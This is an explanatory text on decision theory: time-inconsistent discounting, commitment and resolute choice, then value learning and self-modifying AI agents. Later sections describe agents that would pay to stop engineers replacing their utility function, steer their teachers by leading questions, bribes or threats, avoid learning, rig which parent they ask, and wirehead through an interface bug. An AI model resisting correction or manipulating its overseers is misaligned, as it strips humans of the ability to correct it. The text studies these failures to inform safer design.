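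The condition also explains why Strotz found only one safe form of discounting. Suppose the weight on a reward is a function $w(n)$ of only its delay $n$ in days. A reward that is $n+1$ days away today will be $n$ days away tomorrow, so consistency requires $w(n) = \alpha\, w(n+1)$ for every $n$. Each extra day must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor, $1/\alpha$, which is exponential discounting.

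Hyperbolic discounting, with $w(n) = 1/(1+\kappa n)$, breaks this rule. Economists often use it to describe people, many of whom prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days but, when the 30 days are up, take the \$100 rather than wait one more day. With $\kappa = 1$, the voucher's two rewards are worth 0.91 and 1.25 on day 0. They are equal on day 9, and on day 10 they are worth 10 and 7.5.

An agent can discount hyperbolically and still be consistent if it measures every delay from a fixed starting date instead of from today. The weights for days 10 and 11 are then always 1/11 and 1/12, so the agent waits. But its best action may now depend on the date as well as the state of the world. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), an earlier attempt to use hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning did not account for this need for time-dependent policies. The paper reports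 that a time-consistent method reached high returns faster than the earlier one.

### Naive choice

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best today and assumes it will follow that plan. On day 0 the voucher holder plans to wait, but on day 10 she takes the 10, so she does not carry out the plan that was best on day 0.

Others can profit from her. Suppose the voucher can be redeemed only for the 10, and a dealer offers, for a fee of 1, to exchange it for one that pays 15 on day 11. On day 0 she accepts, because $7.5 - 1$ is more than 5. On day 10 the dealer offers to exchange it back for another fee of 1, and she accepts because $10 - 1$ is more than 7.5. She then has her original voucher and has paid 2 in fees.

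Lattimore and Hutter describe a worse case. At each step an agent can collect a reward or let it grow, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent cares equally about this step and the next, and not at all about anything later. At the first step, it lets the reward grow, intending to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it sees that it could get 3/4 at the third, so it waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting anything. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ would collect 3/4 at the third step. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in the same way as the agent that never collects. Lattimore and Hutter note, though, that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

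Small departures from consistency do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a naive agent's loss, measured by its first discount function, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the discount functions it uses over time. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore cause little loss.

### Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its present action accordingly. Strotz called this consistent planning. The agent rejects any plan it would not carry out and chooses the best of the rest. In their work on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues assume that "realistic" agents have similar foresight.

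If the voucher holder's only choice comes on day 10, this foresight makes no difference. She knows on day 0 that she will take the 10, and she does. But suppose that on day 0 she can exchange the voucher for a fixed payment of 12 on day 12, which is worth 6 to her. If she is naive, she declines because she expects to get the 15, which is worth 7.5. If she is sophisticated, she accepts because she expects to get the 10, which is worth 5.

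She has done the best she can by her day-0 utility, given how she will choose on day 10. Yet she ends up with 12 on day 12, when she could have had 15 on day 11 by waiting. She prefers the 15 on both day 0 and day 10. A serious objection to sophisticated choice is that it can lead to an outcome that the agent ranks below another available one on both days.

Lattimore and Hutter treat sophisticated choice as a game in which each time step has its own player, who chooses one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by that step's discount function. A solution is a policy that no player can improve on by changing only their own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a solution always exists, but there may be several.

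The agent that never collected its reward has two solutions. In one it collects at odd steps, and in the other at even steps. If the second player will collect, the first should wait, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. If the second player will wait, the first should collect the 1/2, because any later reward falls outside the two steps it cares about. Either solution is better than waiting forever, but an agent needs some further reason to expect one rather than the other. Here the first player can determine which one occurs by waiting and relying on the second to collect, but Lattimore and Hutter see the general problem as a reason to use time-consistent discounting.

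### What a commitment is worth

On day 0, waiting is worth 7.5 to the voucher holder and the choice she can expect to make is worth 5. If she is sophisticated, she should therefore be willing to pay up to 2.5 that day to make sure she waits. If she is naive, she will pay nothing, because she thinks she will wait anyway.

She could also arrange a penalty for taking the 10. A fine due on day 10 must be more than 2.5 to change her choice. A fine due on day 11 must be more than 5, because on day 10 she will count it at half its value.

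Strotz's everyday examples of such arrangements include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own decision to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a pension scheme that starts deducting contributions a month after the worker joins and requires a month's notice to leave. The worker then makes each decision about saving well before the money could tempt her. The best-known case is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

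According to Strotz, uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from committing themselves more often. Suppose the shop that issued the voucher has a probability $q$ of failing before it can pay the 15, and the voucher holder will learn on day 10 whether it will fail. If she binds herself to wait whatever she learns, her plan is worth $7.5(1-q)$ on day 0. If she is free to choose, she will take the 10 either way, which is worth 5 on day 0. Binding herself is worse if $q$ is more than 1/3.

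The ideal commitment would make her wait only if the shop is sound. With $q = 0.4$, it would be worth 6.5, compared with 4.5 for the rigid commitment and 5 for no commitment. Good's theorem does not apply because she will not use the news as she now wants to. An agent whose preferences will change has to weigh the benefit of deciding later against the risk that it will then decide differently for reasons it now rejects.

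### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can do without commitment devices. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan, even if another action looks better when the time comes. A resolute voucher holder waits on day 10, as her earlier optimal plan required, and receives 15 without paying anyone to make her wait.

The table compares the three kinds of agent in the three versions of the example. In the third version, the agent can pay 1 on day 0 to remove the option of taking the 10.

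| | Choice on day 10 only | Can also accept 12 on day 12 | Can also pay 1 to rule out the 10 | Day-0 optimum carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes 10 | Declines, then takes 10 | Declines, then takes 10 | No |
| Sophisticated | Takes 10 | Accepts 12 | Pays 1 and gets 15 | Only with the commitment, at a cost of 1 |
| Resolute | Waits for 15 | Declines and waits for 15 | Declines and waits for 15 | Yes |

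According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier defend resoluteness by judging the rationality of a way of deliberating instead of single acts. An agent that always does what serves it best at the moment may do worse overall than one willing to keep to a plan. Michael Bratman adds that a planner should consider how she will later see her choice. This favours waiting, because from day 11 on the voucher holder will wish she had waited, provided she does not discount past rewards. Day 10 is then the only day on which she ranks the 10 first.

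Strotz had already rejected this kind of advice because he thought it irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best just because it once was. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before the time for drinking and keep it whether or not you drink. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a rational agent who has adopted the plan will drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this absurd, because drinking achieves nothing by then. The voucher case is easier to accept, since the agent at least receives a larger reward for sticking to her plan.

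Another question is how an agent manages to be resolute. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* objects that McClennen's idea of commitment takes for granted more basic abilities of evaluation and memory. Advice to be resolute may not help someone who reliably gives in to temptation, and the sophisticated plan may be the best one she can carry out.

### Hammond's argument for consistency

Peter Hammond argued in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) that an agent's choices should depend only on the consequences it can bring about, not on how a problem spreads those choices over time. He also assumed that at any point in a problem, the agent should choose as if the rest were the whole problem. He derived a consistent ranking of outcomes and the independence axiom, one of the main assumptions behind expected utility theory, by applying these principles to every possible problem.

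The voucher holder violates the first principle if she is naive. She gets the 15 if she must make a final choice on day 0, but the 10 if she chooses on day 10, even though the same two outcomes are available in both cases.

McClennen replied by rejecting the second principle. It requires the agent to ignore on day 10 that she made a plan on day 0, and a resolute agent thinks the plan matters. Another objection is that the argument does not show which ranking the agent should give up. It treats the agent on day 0 and the agent on day 10 as a single chooser who ought to have one ranking, but their rankings differ, and each ranking is consistent at the time. Strotz thought that a person over time is in effect many individuals, so that weighing their interests raises the same problems as weighing the interests of different people.

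### Pettigrew's average over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes up the comparison with different people and applies it to changes of value in general. One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values self-direction too much to enjoy police work now, but she expects that the job would change her values until it suited her. Pettigrew proposes that she use her present beliefs together with a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. An act $a$ then has the value

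$$V(a) = \sum_s P^a(s) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U^a_{s,i},$$

where $P^a(s)$ is the probability she now gives to state $s$ if she does $a$, $U^a_{s,i}$ is the utility that her self at time $i$ gives to how things turn out in that state, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1.

For the farmer whose tastes change overnight, waiting without a forecast is worth 7 on both days, while harvesting is worth 6 by Monday's utility function and 8 by Tuesday's. If she gives Monday's function a weight of $w$ and Tuesday's a weight of $1-w$, harvesting is worth $6w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 2w$. She should wait if $w$ is more than 1/2 and harvest if it is less. As long as $w$ stays the same, she will make the same choice on both days.

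But if she always gives her current self a weight of 0.6, harvesting is worth 6.8 on Monday, so she plans to wait, and 7.2 on Tuesday, so she harvests. Averaging hasn't made her consistent, but it has reduced the most she would give up on Monday to bind herself from 1 to 0.2.

Pettigrew recognises this problem. The only principled way he sees to keep the weights constant is to give every self equal weight, and he rejects this because it would alienate people from their own decisions. A person's self in fifty years' time, who may share few of her memories or values, would have as much say as her present self. He therefore lets the weights change and accepts that an agent may pay for a ticket to one musical in the morning, then pay again in the afternoon to exchange it for a ticket to another, which she could have had for free.

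He denies that this makes the agent irrational. She may never meet that pair of offers, and no fixed set of preferences would serve her better in every decision she might face, judged by her standards at each time. This is a reasonable defence of people whose values change, but it means giving up the guarantee that they will carry out their earlier plans.

The average also requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. The result can also depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. In one of his examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. If the prospective parent treats "adopting the child" as a single outcome, the calculation weights their later utilities by the beliefs they will have then,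 and adopting is worth 2, compared with 1 for not adopting. If they treat the two temperaments as separate outcomes, the calculation weights those utilities by the even odds they give now, and adopting is worth 0. Pettigrew says the agent should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of their selves will ever care about. This is hard to do for an agent who does not yet know what they will come to value.

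## Learning which utility function to maximise

Pettigrew's agents do not know what they will come to value, and averaging over their possible selves does not guarantee they will keep to their plans. The problem is easier when what an agent should value depends on a fact she can find out. Suppose a gardener wants to plant whatever her absent employer would prefer. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the employer wants flowers and a 0.4 probability that the employer wants vegetables. She can plant all flowers, all vegetables, or a mixed bed.

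| Planting | Score if the employer wants flowers | Score if the employer wants vegetables | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Vegetables | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Mixed bed | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If she has to decide now, she should plant the mixed bed. If she can phone the employer first, she will plant whatever the employer asks for and score 10 either way. The call raises her expected score by 3. After it she will certainly not plant the mixed bed, which was the best act beforehand, but like the farmer who hears the forecast, she is still following her original plan.

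She wanted to please her employer all along, and the call changed only her beliefs about how to do so. But if the answer was "flowers", an observer might say that the call changed her utility function, because planting vegetables could have pleased her before and now cannot.

### A fixed mixture of candidates

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes agents that treat their whole utility function in this way. Such an agent has several candidate utility functions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and a fixed rule that gives each of them a probability $P(u_i \mid h)$ for every history $h$. It scores a complete history, up to some final step, by the weighted average

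$$\bar u(h) = \sum_i P(u_i \mid h)\,u_i(h),$$

and follows the policy with the highest expected score. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, Cyert and DeGroot had already treated uncertainty about one's values as ordinary statistical inference in the 1970s, with an unknown parameter that the agent learns about by Bayes' rule.

The weights change as the agent learns, but $\bar u$ does not. It scores histories, which is all a utility function has to do. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's design, points out that a rule for changing the utility function according to the history just defines another utility function. The proof that the best plan stays best after new evidence therefore applies to this agent, provided it updates its beliefs about the world by conditioning.

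Partial evidence works in the same way. Suppose the gardener cannot reach her employer but can ask a neighbour who is right 80% of the time. If he says "flowers", the weight on flowers rises to $0.48/0.56$, or about 0.86, and planting flowers is worth 8.57. If he says "vegetables", the weight on vegetables rises to about 0.73, and planting vegetables is worth 7.27. Both are better than the mixed bed, and the plan of following his advice is worth 8. A neighbour who was right only 60% of the time would be no use to her, because she needs a weight above 0.7 on one candidate before she gives up the mixed bed, and neither answer would raise a weight that high.

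The mixture needs a common scale for the candidates, as Pettigrew's average does for different selves. If the vegetable scores were four times as large, then before the gardener asked anyone, vegetables would be worth 16 to her and the mixed bed 15.4, so she would plant vegetables even though the probabilities hadn't changed. Evidence about which candidate is correct doesn't determine how many units of one are worth a unit of the other, so the designer has to decide.

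AI researchers became interested in such agents because writing down the right utility function is hard. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argues that a superintelligent machine will do what its programmers programmed it to do, which may not match what they intended. He discusses systems that would instead learn what to value, for example from labelled training data.

### When an agent has reason to stop learning

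The gardener's phone call is worth making only if she scores each later choice by the weights she will have when she makes it. Suppose she scored her later choices by her present weights instead. With probability 0.6 she would hear "flowers" and plant flowers, which are worth 6 by her present weights. With probability 0.4 she would hear "vegetables" and plant them, which is worth 4. Phoning would then seem to be worth

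$$0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 4 = 5.2,$$

which is less than the 7 she gets from the mixed bed. She would refuse to phone, even if the call were free.

*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can find out where the person is at a small loss of utility. Judged by its present weights, the two destinations are equally good and will remain so, so it has no reason to accept that loss.

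*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows the same error with an example from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which of the two values is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. If the agent scores these outcomes with its present weights, they are worth 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth 1 and it doesn't ask. If it scores them with the weights it will have after the answer, they are worth 1 and 3, so asking is worth 2 and it asks.

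The difference in the formula is whether the probability that a candidate utility function is correct depends on the world the agent ends up in, or only on its present evidence and the action it is considering. Armstrong warns that the mistake is easy to make without noticing, and thinks Dewey partly makes it in his own paper by not distinguishing between worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

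An agent that has only one utility function and expects someone to replace it has no error to correct. Suppose an agent cares only about flowers, and its engineers plan to replace that with a taste for vegetables tonight. Like the farmer who foresees her change of taste, the agent should be willing to give up anything worth less than 10, the value it places on planting flowers tomorrow, to prevent the change. The new function doesn't resolve any uncertainty the agent had about what to value, so the agent loses by the change and learns nothing useful to it.

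Armstrong concludes, as Omohundro did, that most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to them. He thinks the problem is worst for a system that learns its values while operating, because its current values guide its behaviour during the learning. A designer can compensate the agent for the change, or avoid the conflict by including the new utility function among the candidates from the start. The second remedy works only if the designer thought of the function in advance and the agent accepts the engineers' instruction as evidence.

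### The value of refining one's values

The gardener knows what her options are but is unsure how to value them. An agent may also be unsure because she has not yet thought about what an option involves. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. At first, dividing it seems to mean that more for one is less for the other. Then they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

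London and Mohseni call this step refinement. The agent takes her best act $A$, which she values at $U_0(A)$, and splits it into two more specific acts. Before she does so, she does not know what values $u_1$ and $u_2$ she will give them, or what probability $q$ she will give to the first version if she does $A$. They make two main assumptions about her expectations. The reflection principle says that her present valuation equals the valuation she expects to have afterwards:

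$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q u_1 + (1-q)u_2\,\big].$$

The other assumption, refinement uncertainty, is that she gives positive probability to $u_1$ and $u_2$ being different. Without it, she would be sure that thinking further could reveal nothing of interest. The theorem is that, under these assumptions, refining $A$ strictly raises the expected value of her best option if refinement costs nothing.

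The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and strictly larger if they differ and both have positive weight. So $\max(u_1,u_2)$ is never below $q u_1 + (1-q)u_2$, and is above it with positive probability. Its expectation is therefore greater than $U_0(A)$. After refining, the agent can choose the better version, so her best option is worth at least $\max(u_1,u_2)$.

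Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She thinks there is an even chance that all ways of dividing it are worth 5. Otherwise, the division that gives her the seeds is worth 8 and the other is worth 2. If she doesn't think first, she is equally likely to end up with either, so her expected value is still 5. If she does, she can choose the division worth 8 when the difference matters, which raises her expected value to $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6.5$.

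The gain can be zero in Good's theorem but not under these assumptions, because refinement splits the act that the agent was going to choose. The result requires that the agent can choose between the versions of that act. For example, if a coin toss decides who gets the seeds, the arborist gains nothing by noticing that she wants them.

The agent may not stay with any version of $A$, the act that was best before. The reflection principle fixes only the average of her later valuations, so she may find that both versions are worth less than another act and switch to that one. Her refined choice is better in expectation by her later values.

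If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the best policy is to keep refining until the next expected gain is less than the cost. The arborist should therefore spend up to 1.5 on thinking about the orange. In practice, this rule is hard to apply because she must put a probability distribution on the values of distinctions she has not yet drawn, and a poor estimate could make her stop too early or deliberate for too long.

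London and Mohseni also extend the result to games, where Good's theorem can fail because opponents respond to what a player learns. They show that if one player in a simple zero-sum game refines an option, the total payoff in the best equilibrium rises in expectation. This requires the players to think their interests might not be exactly opposed, which rules out games like chess. A higher total does not guarantee that each player gains.

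### When to trust one's later values

The reflection principle for values is modelled on one that Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs in 1984. Roughly, an agent who knows what her future probabilities will be should adopt them now. For an agent that updates by conditioning, a version of the principle follows from the rules of probability. Armstrong gives the derivation, which for two possible answers $o$ and not-$o$ is

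$$P(u_i \mid o)P(o) + P(u_i \mid \text{not-}o)P(\text{not-}o) = P(u_i).$$

The gardener's weight on flowers will be 0.86 if the neighbour says "flowers" and 0.27 if he says "vegetables". The average, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, is the 0.6 she started with.

The principle is unreasonable when the agent expects something other than evidence to change her values. Suppose a shopper values a coat at 50 and knows that after ten minutes with a salesman she will value any coat at 80. If she thinks his talk will give her evidence about the coat, she should value it at 80 already. If she thinks he is just persuasive, she should keep her valuation at 50 and distrust the later one. For the same reason, the voucher holder need not defer on day 0 to the preference she expects to have on day 10.

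An agent can also satisfy the principle and still have no reason to trust her later values. The farmer values waiting at 7 and harvesting at 6. Suppose a pill would give her no information but would change her taste at random, so that she would value harvesting at either 4 or 8 with equal probability. Her expected later valuation of harvesting is 6, as the principle requires. If she scores her choices by her later values, taking the pill is worth $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 8 = 7.5$, which seems to be a gain by the same arithmetic as for the orange. By her present values, taking it is worth $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 6 = 6.5$, which is less than the 7 she gets by waiting.

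So besides satisfying the equation, the agent must regard her later valuation as better informed than her present one. London and Mohseni include this requirement by limiting their theorem to cases where the agent specifies more precisely what she is already committed to, and they set aside experiences that transform her preferences. They also note that reflection principles have recent critics, including Dorst (2024). The limit is sensible, but it leaves the agent with the hard part of the problem, since she may struggle to tell, while her values are changing, whether she is discovering what she cared about or starting to care about something else.

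### Agents that influence what they learn

Even an agent that scores its later choices by its later weights may avoid learning. In another version of Armstrong's example, the agent has worked out that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead it to make one cake, for a utility of 1. Without asking, its weights stay at one half each and causing three deaths is worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

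The fault is in the rule for the weights, which changes them only when someone states the answer, even though the agent already knows what the answer will be. Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics: no action may change the expected later weight on any candidate utility function. He shows that this is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one item or one of the other, and does not yet know which is the easy one. It will find out before acting, so it expects a utility of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. A reliable source then offers to say whether the moral item is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent expects to hear "the hard one". Hearing this would leave the weights at one half each but cut its expected utility to 1, so it avoids the source. To prevent this, the condition has to hold given every relevant fact, such as which item is easy. Armstrong adds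 that this stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

An agent with a good model of people could steer their answers in many ways. Armstrong mentions leading questions, questions timed for when people are tired, bribes and threats. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a button that rewrites the brains of the people who teach it. If the design gives the agent a reason to press the button, the design is faulty, even if the agent's task is only to pick out pictures of the digit 9.

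Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this. (Their reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.) Let $\mu$ stand for a possible environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the weights it assigns always come from beliefs about the environment:

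$$P(u_i \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(u_i \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Here the environment determines the probability that each candidate is correct, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. A learning process is unriggable if, after any history, the expected final mixture $\sum_i P(u_i \mid h)\,u_i$ is the same under every policy. In that case, no policy makes an easy utility function more likely on average.

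Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Because the agent updates by conditioning, its future beliefs about the environment average out to its present beliefs, whatever it does. The weights that depend on those beliefs therefore also average out to their present values.

#### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the two properties with a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and then adopt whichever goal that parent names. Succeeding as a banker is easy and worth 10, while succeeding as a doctor is hard and worth 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the child believes about the parents.

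If the parents are sure to agree, and each answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable, because one goal is already correct and asking either parent reveals it.

If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each goal. But the child can still influence it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain that "banker" is the correct goal, and asking the father makes the child certain that it is "doctor". If the environment determined the goal, both would have to be correct, which is impossible, so the choice of parent must help to determine the goal.

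If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. This isn't learning, because the child picks the goal.

The child still keeps to the plan of asking the mother and becoming a banker, which remains the best plan once she has answered. As in the gardener's case, the mixture $\bar u$ is a fixed function of the history. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the combined function alone whether the process behind it is riggable. Dewey's design therefore guarantees that the agent carries out its original plan, but that plan may include choosing what it learns.

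#### How much harm influence does

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 by asking the mother, whichever goal turns out to be correct. The child still asks her, for a reward of $10 - 1 = 9$, because asking the father leads to the doctor's goal and a reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under both goals, giving a banker 10 instead of 9 and a doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse under every goal in this way. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate functions would lead the agent to do so.

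An unriggable process can go wrong in other ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. With or without the swap, it has a one-half probability of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

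Armstrong and colleagues prove as a partial converse that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that predicts the same observations and leads to the same optimal behaviour. However, the counterpart may use strange utility functions. In one counterpart for the child whose parents answer independently, the correct function when both parents would say "banker" is 3/2 of the banker's function minus 1/2 of the doctor's, which neither parent recommended. The theorem therefore shows that the behaviour is consistent with some way for the environment to fix the goal, but it may not be the way the designers intended.

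They also tested the example with Q-learning agents in a small grid. The money, the father and the stethoscope that marks the doctor's goal are each one step from the agent. The mother is two steps away, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asks nobody keeps equal weights on the two goals. A second, "counterfactual" agent takes the correct goal to be the one the mother would name if asked. The last two columns of the table show how both agents score when judged by that goal.

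| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own weights | Its reward by the mother's goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
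| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent's weights change only when it hears a parent's answer. In the first row, it therefore walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, and in the second, it stays away from both parents. The experiment confirms that simple learning algorithms find these policies when the rule for the weights rewards them. It provides little evidence about how often real training processes contain such rules, because the researchers wrote the rules and chose the mother as the standard.

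#### Learning from what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general repair that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer replaces the agent's actual policy with a fixed default policy and asks what the agent would have learned by following the default. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an agent about a sealed envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the function is. If it must maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the one that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own, but doing so gives it no information about the function it must maximise.

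With this repair, the agent learns about a world in which it acted differently, so it needs a model of that world. The designers have to choose the default policy well and define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers must therefore give up either some of their freedom to correct the agent later or the guarantee that the agent will not steer their corrections.

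The mixture in Dewey's design is a single fixed function only if the agent always looks ahead to the same final step, and no real agent can consider every history that far ahead. An agent that instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead has the moving horizon that kept Lattimore and Hutter's agent from ever collecting its reward. *Value learners & wireheading* adds that such an agent may give up some options to make its later self keep the old end point.

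### Maximising the limit of a sequence

*Updating Utility Functions* (Skalse and Shovelain) proposes another way to refer to a utility function that nobody can yet write down. The designer specifies a process that would produce a sequence of utility functions $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$, each meant to improve on the one before. The agent maximises the limit, $U_\infty$. In the paper's example, the process simulates a group of human brains, which spend years discussing what people value and then write down their best guess, with notes for the next group.

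The agent never has to run this process, which only defines $U_\infty$. It can learn about $U_\infty$ in any way, just as someone can estimate a distant decimal of a number without writing out the digits before it. Skalse and Shovelain expect the agent to gather information about $U_\infty$, to act in ways that are good under most plausible versions of it, and to keep its options open until it knows more. It would not run an unethical experiment to learn about $U_\infty$ if the experiment itself was bad according to $U_\infty$.

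These expectations are reasonable if the limit exists and nothing the agent does can affect it. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, and the agent has a fixed utility function but is uncertain what it is, like the gardener before her phone call. Unlike the gardener, who was uncertain about her employer, this agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so the proofs about conditioning do not directly cover an agent that is still working one out. Skalse and Shovelain acknowledge that their proposal would need good methods for handling this kind of uncertainty, and that nobody could use it as is with a contemporary reinforcement learning agent.

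The limit might also not exist. If each group of simulated people overturned the previous group's conclusions, the sequence could alternate between two utility functions forever. A sequence can also converge to a useless limit even if every function in it ranks outcomes the same way. For example, if $U_i$ is $U_1$ divided by $i$, the limit assigns zero to every outcome, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The designer can prevent this by holding the scale fixed.

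Even a good limit may be hard to use, because an agent can't infer anything about it from the first thousand functions in a sequence without knowing something about how fast the sequence converges. One commenter on the proposal argues that the agent must be able to guess enough about $U_\infty$ from the current function to act competently, and that most of the difficulty is hidden in the choice of process. This objection is largely right, since the proposal explains what an agent could do with a process that converges on human values, but not how to find one.

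Skalse and Shovelain also see a problem with where the process gets its information. If it is allowed to use only what is available when the designers switch the agent on, it may lack facts about people that it needs. If it is allowed to ask for new information, for instance through a survey, the agent can influence the survey and therefore the limit, like the child who chooses which parent to ask. A counterfactual definition could help by referring to the answers people would have given without the agent's interference, but the agent would then have to estimate those answers.

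The agent would also resist any change that stopped it from aiming at $U_\infty$. Skalse and Shovelain count this as an advantage, and it is one if the designers chose the right process. If they chose the wrong one and later tried to replace it with a better one, the agent would judge the replacement by the limit of the old process, so it would have the same reason to resist.

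## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

Skalse and Shovelain's agent would resist a designer who tried to replace its goal. An agent that can edit its own program can replace the goal itself, and will do so if the change scores higher than leaving the program alone. Whether it scores higher depends on how the agent calculates the value of its actions. Omohundro had argued informally that a capable system would keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this claim for one way of calculating value and showed that it fails for two others.

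### Choosing a move and a successor

Every action in their model has two parts, $a=(m,\pi')$. The agent makes a move $m$ in the world and chooses the policy $\pi'$ that will pick its next action. If it chooses the policy it already has, it leaves itself unmodified. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function $u'$, and its later self acts optimally according to $u'$.

The two versions give the agent almost the same powers. An agent that chooses a utility function also chooses a policy that is optimal under that function. It can install any policy by choosing a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

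The agent can't choose from every policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are always more policies than actions, and some policies cannot be part of any action. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose from a list of names, such as computer programs. They prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy to the list.

The model lets the agent make any modification on the list at any step. No real machine has this much control over itself, but Everitt and colleagues wanted to show that an agent could have such control without using it to harm itself.

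They also assume modification-independence, which means that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on modifications. For the same moves, the agent expects the same observations and assigns the resulting history the same utility, whichever policy it has installed. A modification can therefore help or hurt the agent only by changing its later moves.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its first utility function is the latest reward. But the interface has a bug that lets the agent type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives every history a score of 1.

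For example, suppose a good move earns 0.6 on average, a random legal move earns 0.2, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Playing well forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$, playing at random forever is worth 2, and the highest possible total is 10. After typing the command, the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it plays at random.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic Q-values

Everitt and colleagues define three Q-values for an action that installs the policy $\pi'$ or the utility function $u'$:

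$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u'(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig},\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi'}(hae)\,\big]$$

The superscripts stand for hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. V-values follow from Q-values as before. The ignorant and realistic formulas score every step with the agent's present utility function, $u$. The hedonistic formula scores each step with the utility function that the agent installs at that step.

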